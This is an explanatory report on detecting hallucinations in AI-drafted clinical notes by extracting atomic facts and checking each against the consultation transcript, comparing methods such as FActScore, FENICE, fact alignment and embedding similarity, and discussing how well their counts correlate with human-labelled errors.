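# Detecting hallucinations in AI-written clinical summaries by checking each fact against the transcript

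## What is a hallucination in a clinical summary, and why look for it fact by fact?

Ambient scribes are programs that record a medical consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. Hospitals buy them because documentation takes up much of a clinician's day, and uptake has been quick. Of the 2,784 US hospitals that ran the Epic records system in June 2025, 62.6% belonged to health systems that had installed or were installing an ambient tool, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026).

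Language models that draft clinical summaries sometimes add things that nobody said or misstate what was said. Researchers call such content hallucination. One way to detect it is to break the draft into single facts and check each one against the transcript of the conversation. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) tested several forms of this check at Amazon.

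### From speech to note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the scribe's workflow as a chain in which each stage works only on the output of the stage before. A phone, tablet or laptop records the voices and room noise as numbers, which speech recognition software converts into text. Often more than one wording fits the audio, especially when people talk over each other or use specialist terms, and the software picks a likely one. Further processing may identify who spoke. A language model then uses the transcript and formatting instructions to write a draft, which the clinician reads, corrects and signs. For example, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes an in-house scribe at Singapore General Hospital that labels the speaker and language of each word, then uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the transcript into a note, even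 when speakers mix languages.

Errors early in this chain can carry through to later steps. If the software attributes a clinician's question about chest pain to the patient, the note can list chest pain as a symptom.

Many drafts are SOAP notes, with sections for Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (examination findings and test results), Assessment (the clinician's evaluation) and Plan (treatment, further tests and follow-up). Conversations do not follow that order, and they are much longer than the notes. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) provides 207 role-played consultations with matching notes, which much of the later research uses. Its transcripts average 1,302 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 55 turns of speech, and its notes average 490 tokens in 49 sentences. In PriMock57, a smaller public set of role-played consultations, the transcripts average 1,489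 tokens and the notes only 161. The notes are therefore a bit over a third as long as the conversations in ACI-BENCH and about a ninth as long in PriMock57, so the amount of material to check differs greatly between the two sets.

The wording also differs, because patients mostly use everyday words while notes use medical terms and clipped phrases that may never occur in the conversation. Two notes can also organize the same content differently. For example, Yim and colleagues show one note with past medical history under its own heading and another that merges it into a general history section. A checker therefore cannot just search the transcript for the note's words, or expect the evidence for neighbouring lines to be in the same part of the transcript.

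### Unsupported, untrue and missing

In this report, a hallucination is content in a summary that its source contradicts or does not support. The usual definition comes from research on news articles. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document, except for paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. Exempting inferences does little harm in news, but it causes considerable trouble in medicine, where clinicians routinely infer things.

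An omission is relevant content from the source that the summary leaves out. Omissions are harder to define than hallucinations because someone has to judge what is relevant. *For the record* points out that transcription requires fidelity to the spoken words, whereas writing a note requires judgement about what to include. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had their reviewers mark a missing transcript sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. Checking the facts in a summary cannot reveal omissions, because the missing facts are not in the summary.

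Faithfulness to a source is also different from truth. A faithful summary contains only what its source supports, so if the source is wrong, the summary will be wrong too. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the scribe transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a Dutch sentence meaning that the patient reports no fun. If a model copied that sentence into the note, the note would be faithful to the transcript, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

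The opposite case is a statement that is true but has no support in the source. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) call a summary with such a statement "accurate but inconsistent". Clinical notes can contain many statements of this kind. The notes in ACI-BENCH originally included details that their writers had added for realism, such as a blood pressure of 124/82 that nobody mentions in the conversation. Yim and colleagues had annotators find and remove these details. In a real clinic, that reading could have come from the monitor. A check against the transcript would still flag it, but a check against the patient's record might confirm it. *CuraView* (2026) uses the record in this way to look for contradictions in discharge summaries. Anyone who calls a statement hallucinated therefore needs to say which source it was checked against.

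Whether unsupported but true additions matter is debatable. Maynez and colleagues would accept them when they improve a summary, although over 90% of the additions in their sample of news summaries were wrong. The case for accepting them looks weaker in a clinical note. The phrase "supple without thyromegaly", another of the unsupported details in ACI-BENCH, describes a normal neck and also implies that somebody examined it. The neck may well be normal, but if nobody felt it, a later reader will rely on an examination that never happened.

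### Misrepresented or added

Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic error misrepresents something in the source, and an extrinsic error adds something that the source does not contain. (BN and colleagues swap the two labels when they describe a news dataset, which can confuse anyone who reads the papers side by side.)

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found both intrinsic and extrinsic errors when they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the clinician explicitly took back a treatment, but notes from two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. This is an intrinsic error because the treatment comes up in the conversation but the notes reverse its status. Extrinsic errors included invented patient identities in notes from products that had no access to a patient record.

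Some cases fall between the two. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues class this as history rewritten as examination. The note took the description from the conversation and presented it as findings from an examination that did not happen.

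Asgari and colleagues use a finer scheme for clinical notes. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences their reviewers found, 43% were fabrications, with no evidence in the transcript, and 30% were negations, in which the note denies a clinically relevant fact. Another 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% asserted a cause the transcript did not give. The negations worried them most because they appeared mainly in the plan and contradicted the conversation. A reader who was not present cannot easily tell which version is right.

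Those 191 sentences were 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, and the reviewers marked 3.45% of transcript sentences as omissions. Kornblith (2025) reports that 42% of whole summaries contained hallucinations and 47% contained omissions, based on 100 past emergency department visits. Both studies used GPT-4, which is now an old model, but Fox and colleagues tested products in the summer of 2026 and still found at least one verified failure, omissions included, in 31.3% of 565 notes.

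The first two figures are closer than they look. In the Asgari study, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated, an average of one for every 2.4 notes. The study's reviewers judged that 44% of the hallucinations could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. All of the study's authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes an AI scribe.

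### Why a score for the whole note fits badly

Errors this sparse are a problem for any measure that gives a whole document a single score. A note can contain forty correct statements and one dangerous error, say about a drug allergy, and a fair overall score would still be high.

Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BERTScore have further weaknesses. Both score a summary by its resemblance to a reference summary, normally one that a person wrote. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that the two summaries share. BERTScore compares them word by word using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning in context, so that similar words count as well as identical ones. A new consultation has no reference summary, and even when one exists, resemblance to it is a poor guide to error. For example, "patient denies chest pain" and "patient reports chest pain" share three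 of their four words but have opposite meanings.

Entailment is closer to what a checker needs. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The patient takes metformin every morning" entails "the patient takes metformin", but not the other way round. Researchers have trained models to estimate the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. A checker can use the transcript as the first text and the note as the second, so it doesn't need a reference summary.

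The amount of text an entailment model compares at once greatly affects its result. Laban and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the source document. When they gave an entailment model the whole document and the whole summary, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Their method, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. Its simpler version keeps, for each summary sentence, the score of the source sentence that supports it best. In the example, those scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence is easy to identify. AlignScore, a later measure, also relies on sentence-level entailment.

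SummaC then averages its sentence scores, which gives 0.67 here, compared with 0.985 without the third sentence. That drop is easy to see in a three-sentence summary. But in a note of 49 sentences, the average length in ACI-BENCH, one sentence at 0.04 among 48 at 0.98 would still leave an average of 0.96, which hides the low score. This may partly explain why BN and colleagues found that most of these measures hardly track hallucinations in clinical notes.

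### The atomic fact

Even a sentence is often too large a unit to check. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) studied biographies written by ChatGPT and found that sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Some earlier researchers labelled such sentences as partially supported, but different people apply that label differently. Others rejected the whole sentence if any part of it was unsupported, so a sentence with one error counted the same as one that was entirely wrong.

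Min and colleagues used the atomic fact as their unit, meaning a short statement that carries one piece of information, and later work such as *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps that definition. BN and colleagues give the example "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension", which contains three atomic facts: the patient is 35 years old, is male, and has hypertension (high blood pressure). If the transcript confirms the age and sex but never mentions blood pressure, a single label for the sentence would have to be "partly supported" or "unsupported". Checking each fact separately shows that the unsupported one is the diagnosis, which is also the one that could lead to a prescription.

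This gain depends on some assumptions. Min and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because these assumptions hold fairly well there. All three hold less well for a consultation. Clinicians and patients correct themselves partway through, as with the retracted treatment. A wrong age is rarely as serious as a wrong allergy, and two competent doctors can disagree about whether a patient's remarks amount to a diagnosis. A count of unsupported facts is therefore less objective than it looks, though these problems don't make atomic facts the wrong unit.

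A person or a model also has to decide whether each fact has support. Asgari and colleagues had at least two doctors review every note, at a cost of £5 per doctor per note, and senior clinicians then checked the results. They consider human review too expensive to sustain for large amounts of data. The common substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that researchers prompt to assess another model's output. An LLM judge can give a whole note a single mark, with the drawbacks already described, or it can judge each fact separately.

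## How does the method turn a transcript and a summary into a count of unsupported facts?

Suppose a patient tells a doctor that her right knee has hurt for two weeks and that stairs make it worse. She says she takes ibuprofen 400 mg for it, and the doctor says they will arrange an X-ray. A scribe drafts this note: "Two-week history of right knee pain, worse on stairs. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg twice daily. No drug allergies. Likely osteoarthritis. Plan: X-ray."

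A language model first rewrites the note as a list of atomic facts. Each fact has to make sense on its own, so "twice daily" becomes "the patient takes ibuprofen twice daily". The knee note yields ten facts, and the next step is to look for evidence for each one in the conversation.

| Fact from the summary | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|
| The patient has knee pain | Yes |
| The pain is in the right knee | Yes |
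| The pain has lasted two weeks | Yes |
| Stairs make the pain worse | Yes |
| The patient takes ibuprofen | Yes |
| The ibuprofen dose is 400 mg | Yes |
| The patient takes ibuprofen twice daily | None |
| The patient has no drug allergies | None |
| The patient likely has osteoarthritis | Only by inference |
| The doctor will arrange an X-ray | Yes |

The checker can look for evidence in two main ways. In fact alignment, a model also rewrites the transcript as a list of facts (seven in this case), and the checker looks for matches between the two lists. In transcript lookup, the checker compares each summary fact with the transcript itself. Either way, the summary facts without a match are the unsupported facts, and the method counts them.

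The count here is 2 or 3. The conversation mentions neither allergies nor how often the patient takes ibuprofen, so those two facts are unsupported under any standard. The diagnosis is a third unsupported fact if the review standard doesn't accept clinical inferences.

The count does not include omissions, but fact alignment does produce the list of transcript facts needed to search for them.

### The count and the ratio

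Let C be the list of summary facts, n the number of facts in it, and D the source, which here is the transcript. The count of unsupported facts, H, and the fact precision, P, are then:

H = the number of facts c in C that D does not support

P = (n − H) / n

In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) write the same ratio as an average. Each fact gets a 1 if the source entails it and a 0 if not, and precision is the average of these values. The knee note has a precision of 0.8 if the checker accepts the diagnosis and 0.7 if it does not. A contradicted fact gets the same 0 as one that never came up, so writing "left knee" would lower the note's precision as much as inventing a statement that the patient has no allergies.

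The count of unsupported facts and the precision can rank two notes differently because only precision takes length into account. A longer note with 3 unsupported facts out of 30 has a worse count than the knee note, which has 2 out of 10, but a better precision (0.9 against 0.8).

This also happens with real data. In the human evaluation by Min and colleagues, biographies by the early OpenAI model InstructGPT had an average of 26.3 facts and a precision of 42.5%, while ChatGPT's had 34.7 facts and a precision of 58.3%. These figures work out to about 15 unsupported facts per biography for each model, even though ChatGPT's precision was much higher.

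A model can improve its score on either measure in undesirable ways. It can lower its count by writing less, and an empty note has a count of zero. It can raise its precision by padding the note with safe statements. Ten more supported facts would raise the knee note's precision from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the invented allergy status would still be in it. Min and colleagues warn that a model may also score higher on precision by producing fewer facts, and recommend reporting the average number of facts next to the score.

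The count seems more useful to a clinician correcting a draft, since it shows how many things need fixing. But it is a poor way to compare results across datasets. A model with the same rate of unsupported facts on both datasets would probably have a higher count on ACI-BENCH than on PriMock57, because the ACI-BENCH notes are longer.

The ratio is also more sensitive than the count to the size of the unit. BN and colleagues tested a sentence-level version of their method for comparison. Two or three of the knee note's five sentences contain something unsupported. The count stays at 2 or 3, but precision falls to 0.6 or 0.4, because the sentence with the invented schedule is marked unsupported even though its drug and dose are correct.

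### From biographies to clinical notes

People split summaries into small units by hand long before language models could do it. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to van Halteren and Teufel, who called their unit a factoid in 2003, and to the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau published in 2004.

FActScore, the 2023 method for checking biographies, used language models for most of this work. For the human evaluation, InstructGPT generated the atomic facts, annotators corrected them, and other annotators looked each one up in Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and gives them to a language model with one fact and the question "True or False?" *OpenFActScore* calls splitting the text into facts "atomic fact generation" and checking them "atomic fact validation". Most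 later methods have the same two steps but differ in what they compare the facts with.

*DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to clinical notes, including those in ACI-BENCH. GPT-4 splits both the generated note and a human-written reference note into facts, which DocLens calls claims. Claim recall is the share of the reference note's claims that the generated note entails. Claim precision is the share of the generated note's claims that the reference note entails.

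Neither measure uses the transcript. If the reference note had left out the stairs, including them would lower the knee note's claim precision even though the patient mentioned them. Xie and colleagues intended this, because they use claim precision to measure conciseness and assume that a human writer includes only what is important. But a claim can therefore fail in DocLens without being a hallucination. To check a note against the conversation, DocLens has the model cite the turns of speech behind each statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited turns fully support.

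Munnangi and colleagues adapted the DocLens formulas to test the extraction step. They had language models split 2,168 clinical notes into facts and compared each list with the note it came from. Fact precision here is the share of extracted facts that the note entails. Fact recall is the share of the note's sentences that the list of facts entails, so a low recall means the extractor lost material. A weighted version gives more weight to sentences with several facts and ignores fragments such as stray numbers. The same test could be useful before fact alignment, because a fact missing from the transcript's list can make a correct statement in the note look unsupported.

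FENICE and FIZZ, both from 2024, check news summaries and use an entailment model instead of an LLM judge to compare facts with the source. In FENICE (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024), GPT-3.5 or a smaller model trained to imitate it extracts the facts from the summary. For each fact, the entailment model estimates the probability that each source sentence entails it and the probability that the sentence contradicts it. FENICE subtracts the second probability from the first and keeps the highest result for each fact, so the reader can also see which sentence is the best evidence.

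A single source sentence often lacks the context needed to check a fact. In one FENICE example, a fact names the rugby player Billy Vunipola, but the matching source sentence mentions only "the 24-years-old player", and the pair scores 0.6. FENICE therefore uses coreference resolution, which identifies expressions that refer to the same person or thing, to put the name into the source sentence. It then scores the pair again. If the fact still scores below 0.8, FENICE compares it with passages of five sentences and then with the whole document. The score for the summary is the mean of the scores for its facts.

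FIZZ first applies coreference resolution to both texts. During extraction, language models sometimes add facts that are not in the summary. For example, from a sentence about a mass that rose above sea level, the extractor produced the fact "The mass is a noun". FIZZ therefore removes any fact that the summary does not entail. Without this filter, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 64.7% on one set of news summaries but rose slightly on another, from 69.3% to 70.0%. Like FENICE, FIZZ scores each fact by its best-matching sentence, and when no single sentence is enough, it adds neighbouring ones, up to three in total.

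FIZZ's score for the whole summary is the lowest score of any fact. Suppose the supported facts in the knee note scored exactly 1 and the others exactly 0. FENICE would then give the note 0.8 or 0.7, the same as its fact precision. FIZZ would give it 0, the same score it would give a note with one unsupported fact or with nine. The minimum is a sensible choice for deciding whether a summary contains any error, but it doesn't show how many there are. To get a count from either method, one would have to choose a cut-off for the individual fact scores.

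In *uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an entailment model first scores each whole sentence of a medical summary against the source. The system keeps the sentences that clearly pass, rejects those that clearly fail, and saves some effort by splitting only the uncertain ones into atomic facts. It then deletes the unsupported facts instead of counting them. This shortcut works only if the model gives uncertain scores to sentences that mix supported and unsupported facts. If "Takes ibuprofen 400 mg twice daily" passed as a whole, the system would not check the invented schedule separately.

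### What changes when the source is one conversation

Wikipedia is far too big to fit into a prompt, so the automatic version of FActScore depends on retrieving the right passages. A consultation transcript is short enough for a language model to read all at once, so the method can skip retrieval and avoid the errors it introduces.

Missing evidence is also easier to interpret when the source is a transcript rather than Wikipedia. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts that their annotators had marked as unsupported and found that 10% of the labels were wrong, typically because the person's own Wikipedia page did not mention the fact. For example, one man's work for the newspaper *Românul* appeared on the newspaper's page but not on his. With a clinical summary, the transcript is the only source, so if the conversation never mentions allergies, "no drug allergies" is unsupported.

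A model's background knowledge causes different problems when it checks biographies and when it checks clinical summaries. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's biographies without any passages from Wikipedia, it estimated their precision at 82.1%, almost twice the 42.5% that human annotators found. With retrieved passages, its estimate fell to 47.6%. In the clinical case, a model is unlikely to have learned anything during training about the patient with the sore knee. But it has learned a great deal about knee pain and painkillers, so it may accept a statement because it is medically plausible, even if the transcript doesn't support it.

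Facts are also harder to match to spoken conversation than to encyclopedia text. The doctor may ask which knee hurts and the patient may answer "the right one". Neither turn contains the whole fact, so a checker that reads one sentence at a time could wrongly flag "the pain is in the right knee". The longer passages used in FENICE and FIZZ should help.

They help less when speakers correct themselves. Suppose the patient says early on that she takes ibuprofen, and later remembers that it is paracetamol. The earlier sentence still entails "the patient takes ibuprofen", so a method that keeps the best-matching sentence will use it. FENICE's penalty for contradiction does not solve this, because it lowers only the score of the later sentence, and FENICE uses the higher score of the earlier one. FENICE also would not check a longer passage, since it does that only for facts with low scores. A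 checker for consultations has to take later corrections into account, such as the retraction of the treatment that two commercial scribes recorded as given.

### The variants in the Amazon study

BN and colleagues compared several ways to count the unsupported facts in a summary. The simplest gives a language model the transcript and the summary in a single prompt and asks how many facts in the summary lack support. The model has to split the summary into facts, compare them with the transcript and count the unsupported ones without writing out these steps.

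A count alone is hard to check. If the model answers 2 for the knee note, it may have counted the schedule and the allergies, or it may have missed the allergies and wrongly counted the diagnosis. A total can be right even when many of the individual judgements are wrong. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single facts better than a checker built on a small Llama model. Yet the Llama checker came closer to the true overall score for two of the three models they studied, because it did not consistently overestimate or underestimate support.

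Another version uses a single prompt to have the model list the unsupported facts, then counts the entries. This is an improvement because a clinician can compare each entry with the transcript. But the list omits the supported facts, so it doesn't provide the total needed to calculate precision. If the allergies are not on the list, the model may have classified them as supported or may never have checked them. The model may also combine two errors in one entry, which makes the count too low.

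Fact alignment uses a language model to extract facts from the summary and from the transcript, and then, in a separate step, to compare the two lists. A reviewer can check all the intermediate results to see whether a wrong count came from extraction or from comparison.

The list of transcript facts is the method's weak point. A conversation contains much more material than a note, and the extractor will miss some of it. If it leaves out the stairs, the fact about the stairs in the knee note has no match, and the count rises to 3 or 4 even though the note is correct on that point. Adding a false fact to the list is more dangerous because it can hide a hallucination. If the extractor adds "the patient has no known allergies", perhaps because clinical notes so often contain that phrase, the same hallucination in the note would have a match and go uncounted. Applying FIZZ's filter to the transcript's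 facts as well could remove such an addition.

**Fact alignment by embeddings** replaces the language model's comparison with arithmetic. An embedding model gives every fact a single embedding, or vector, and the checker compares every summary fact with every transcript fact. For the knee note, that means 10 × 7 = 70 pairs. The measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

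The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. BN and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75, so a summary fact counts as unsupported if none of its pairs reaches that value. They tried both MiniLM, a small general-purpose embedding model, and BioBERT, an embedding model trained on biomedical text.

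The method is cheap, but similarity is not the same as support. The vectors for "the patient has fever" and "the patient denies fever" tend to be close together, because both sentences are about fever. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, give cosine similarities for short medical phrases, using MiniLM and a newer embedding model trained on medical text:

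| Pair of phrases | Should they match? | MiniLM | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of tumour" / "Evidence of tumour" | No | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" / "No history of diabetes" | No | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| "Bladder" / "Head-and-neck" | No | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| "Heart attack" / "Myocardial infarction" | Yes | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| "CHF" / "Congestive heart failure" | Yes | 0.20 | 0.74 |

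With a threshold of 0.75, MiniLM gets four of these five pairs wrong, accepting both pairs of opposites and rejecting both pairs of synonyms. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the opposites score higher than the synonyms. The medical model correctly matches "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", but it scores the opposites even higher than MiniLM does and would also match the bladder with the head and neck. Spaanderman and colleagues chose the medical model for their own work and recommend handling negation separately, with fixed categories.

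Newer general-purpose embedding models have the same weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a negated copy of one sentence from each pair. Among pairs rated nearly equivalent, the models placed the two original sentences closer together than the sentence and its negation in only 77% of cases. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two harmless words added and 0.98 to its negation. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) had already found the same pattern in a small set of biomedical sentences.

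This is a serious flaw in a clinical checker, since negations were common among the hallucinations Asgari and colleagues found. A related problem appears in the knee note, where "The patient takes ibuprofen twice daily" is likely to score high against "the patient takes ibuprofen" because the added schedule changes little of the sentence. The method might well catch the allergies, which resemble nothing in the conversation, but miss the schedule.

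In **transcript lookup**, a language model receives the full transcript and checks whether it supports each summary fact. This method uses neither embeddings nor a list of transcript facts, so nothing can get lost in extracting that list. The model can also combine a question with its answer or account for a later correction.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives a worked example of checking a note directly against a conversation. A patient and doctor talk about "the new medication" without naming it, and the note records it as amitriptyline 50 mg nightly. The transcript shows that the patient started a drug and that her headaches improved, but it doesn't include the drug's name, dose or schedule. A fact-by-fact lookup should flag all three. It might flag them twice because the note repeats them in the plan, so the extractor has to remove duplicates to count each error only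 once.

Looking up each fact in the transcript still depends on the checking model's judgement, and a model that is too lenient will miss hallucinations. In Min and colleagues' tests, most of ChatGPT's errors were unsupported facts that it marked as supported. A lenient model could find "ibuprofen 400 mg" in the knee transcript and also accept "twice daily", which the transcript doesn't support.

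One way to limit this is to require evidence for every decision. In *Beyond WER* (2026), which tests scribes on noisy recordings, a language model drafts the record and attaches word-for-word quotes from the transcript to the fields that matter for safety. The model then checks the draft and may only remove content. Finally, a simple program discards every quote that does not appear exactly in the transcript and empties any of those fields that has no quote left. The resulting record can be less complete, but a reader can trace it to the transcript.

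The exact match rules out invented quotes, but it does not test whether a real quote supports the fact. "Ibuprofen 400 mg" would pass as a quote for "twice daily", so the model doing the checking would still have to detect that the quote gives no schedule.

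## How well does the count track real hallucinations?

A count of unsupported facts is useful only if it goes up when a summary contains more errors. To test that, BN and colleagues built two collections of summaries whose errors had already been counted in another way. In one, they created the errors themselves, so they knew the number. In the other, medical scribes (people trained to write clinical notes) looked for errors that language models had made on their own.

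### Errors created by deleting facts

The first collection, Leave-N-Out, is based on the consultations in ACI-BENCH. The researchers deleted N facts from a transcript and left the summary unchanged. In the knee consultation, with N = 1, they might delete the patient's remark about stairs. The note would still say that stairs make the pain worse, but this correct statement would become a hallucination because nobody in the edited transcript says so. This method produces a known number of errors without anyone having to search for them or write fake ones.

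It is hard to delete a fact completely from a transcript. People repeat themselves, and a reply often reveals the remark it answers, as when the doctor says "then try to avoid stairs for now". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a similar difficulty with deleting facts from notes. In that study, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks. If a second mention survives in a Leave-N-Out transcript, the transcript still supports that fact, so the summary contains fewer than N hallucinations.

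A note can also contain details that its transcript doesn't support. Yim and colleagues removed many of these from the ACI-BENCH notes but deliberately kept some where deletion would have damaged the note, such as "type II" after "diabetes" or "of the head" after "MRI". A checker that flags "type II" is right, but N doesn't include it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an audit of 45 ACI-BENCH notes against their transcripts, which found material discrepancies in every note, 7.1 on average. Some were omissions, which don't affect the count, but others were plain errors or tentative remarks that the notes had turned into firm diagnoses. A summary based on these notes may therefore contain hallucinations even when N is 0.

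Leave-N-Out has 570 transcripts, but ACI-BENCH has only 207 consultations, so many of the transcripts must be versions of the same conversations. They therefore provide less independent evidence than 570 separate consultations would.

### Errors that models made on their own

The second collection consists of summaries by four language models. Scribes checked them using four labels: hallucination, inference, misunderstanding and no error. BN and colleagues add up the first three to get N for each summary.

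This standard is strict. In the knee note, "The patient likely has osteoarthritis" would probably count as an inference and raise N by one. *CARE* (2026), which also labels sentences in ACI-BENCH notes against the dialogue, counts synthesis and clinical interpretation as supported. Under those rules, many of the inferences would not count toward N, and a method that scores well against one version of N could score worse against the other.

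In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort tests of hallucination detectors by where the errors come from. Natural errors arise while a model does its intended task. Semi-natural errors also come from a model, but researchers provoke them, for example by withholding a text that the model needs to answer a question. Researchers create synthetic errors by changing the output or the evidence directly. Leave-N-Out is synthetic because its statements had support until the researchers removed it. Belikova and Rykov warn that success on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. The two Amazon collections allow a direct test of this for clinical summaries.

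### Correlation as the yardstick

BN and colleagues judge each method by its Pearson correlation with N. If x is the method's output for a summary, y is the N for that summary, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all summaries, the correlation is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The top of the fraction is large when summaries with an above-average N also get an above-average output. The bottom scales the result to lie between −1 and 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

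Correlation can be used to compare methods whose outputs have different units. AlignScore gives a summary one score, FENICE gives the average of its fact scores, and the fact-based methods from Amazon give a count. But correlation doesn't measure whether a count is accurate. Suppose five summaries contain 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 errors, and a checker reports 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Its correlation with the true counts is 1, even though it reports five too many errors in every summary. That checker could still rank the summaries correctly, but a clinician would soon stop using it.

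Another problem is that BN and colleagues report absolute correlations, which hide the sign. A count should rise with N, while a score such as AlignScore should fall, so absolute values put both kinds of method on one scale. They also make a method that gives better scores to worse summaries look as good as one that works properly. This is unlikely to matter for a correlation of 0.45, but one of 0.06 could easily have either sign.

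| Method | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Single prompt, asks for a count | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Single prompt, asks for a list | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Fact alignment by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Fact alignment by BioBERT embeddings | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Transcript lookup by a language model | 0.22 | 0.16 |

FENICE does best of all the approaches on removed facts but almost fails on natural errors. The two versions of fact alignment do nearly as well as FENICE on removed facts and are clearly the best on natural errors. Asking for a list is the only approach that does better on natural errors than on removed facts.

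BN and colleagues conclude that performance on removed facts does not reliably predict performance on natural errors. The table supports this, although much of the mismatch comes from FENICE. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.18 across all seven methods and 0.60 without FENICE.

The researchers also conclude that their own detectors based on language models generalize well from the removed facts in Leave-N-Out to natural errors. This is true of fact alignment, whose correlation falls from 0.43 to 0.36. But it overstates the results for the single-prompt count, which loses almost half its correlation, and for transcript lookup, which was weak to begin with. Natural errors are also the fairer test, because the researchers developed these detectors on Leave-N-Out.

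Splitting a summary into atomic facts is evidently not enough to clearly outperform whole-summary scores on natural clinical errors. FENICE also extracts atomic facts, but it did barely better than AlignScore on these errors, even though Scirè and colleagues reported that it had the highest average result on AggreFact, a standard benchmark for the factuality of summaries. FENICE compares the facts with the source differently from fact alignment, and it averages the results, while fact alignment counts them.

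BN and colleagues also tested the methods on XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. The order changes again there, with AlignScore leading at 0.28. The human labels come from Maynez and colleagues, who had three annotators mark hallucinated words in summaries of 500 articles. Four systems that predate large language models wrote most of the summaries, and journalists wrote the rest.

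Single-sentence summaries suit a method like AlignScore because no other sentence's good score can hide a bad one. Errors are also far more common in this set than in clinical notes. All three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73% to 79% of summaries, depending on the system. Maynez and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.43 between an entailment model's scores and their annotators' judgements of faithfulness. Spearman's correlation compares ranks, so this figure doesn't show that the older model beats AlignScore.

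### How much does a correlation of 0.37 say?

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For the best result on natural errors, that share is 0.37² = 0.137, or about 14%. If someone used the BioBERT count to predict the number of errors in a summary, their typical prediction error would be only 7% smaller than if they guessed the average every time.

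Some of the remaining 86% may come from noise in N. If scribes overlook an error or disagree about an inference, even a perfect checker could not reach a correlation of 1. But that noise is unlikely to explain all of it, and a clinician can't use a count this loosely related to N to decide whether a particular note is safe to sign.

The gaps between methods are also uncertain. BN and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.10 and more for the natural errors, so a gap of 0.01 between the two versions of fact alignment is meaningless. Fact alignment's lead over the single-prompt list, 0.36 against 0.23, is only a little more than one standard deviation. Its lead over AlignScore is about three, which is harder to dismiss. BN and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 0.00 for BioBERT on natural errors. That cannot include the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of summaries,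 which would change a correlation of 0.37 by more than that.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, found the same weakness across research on summary evaluation. Researchers usually reported correlations without confidence intervals, and the intervals were wide when Deutsch and colleagues calculated them. As a rough guide, the textbook formula gives a correlation of 0.37 from 100 independent summaries a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.53. The formula assumes normally distributed data, which error counts are not, so Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling instead. Bootstrapping, a resampling method, involves drawing many new samples from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the correlation varies.

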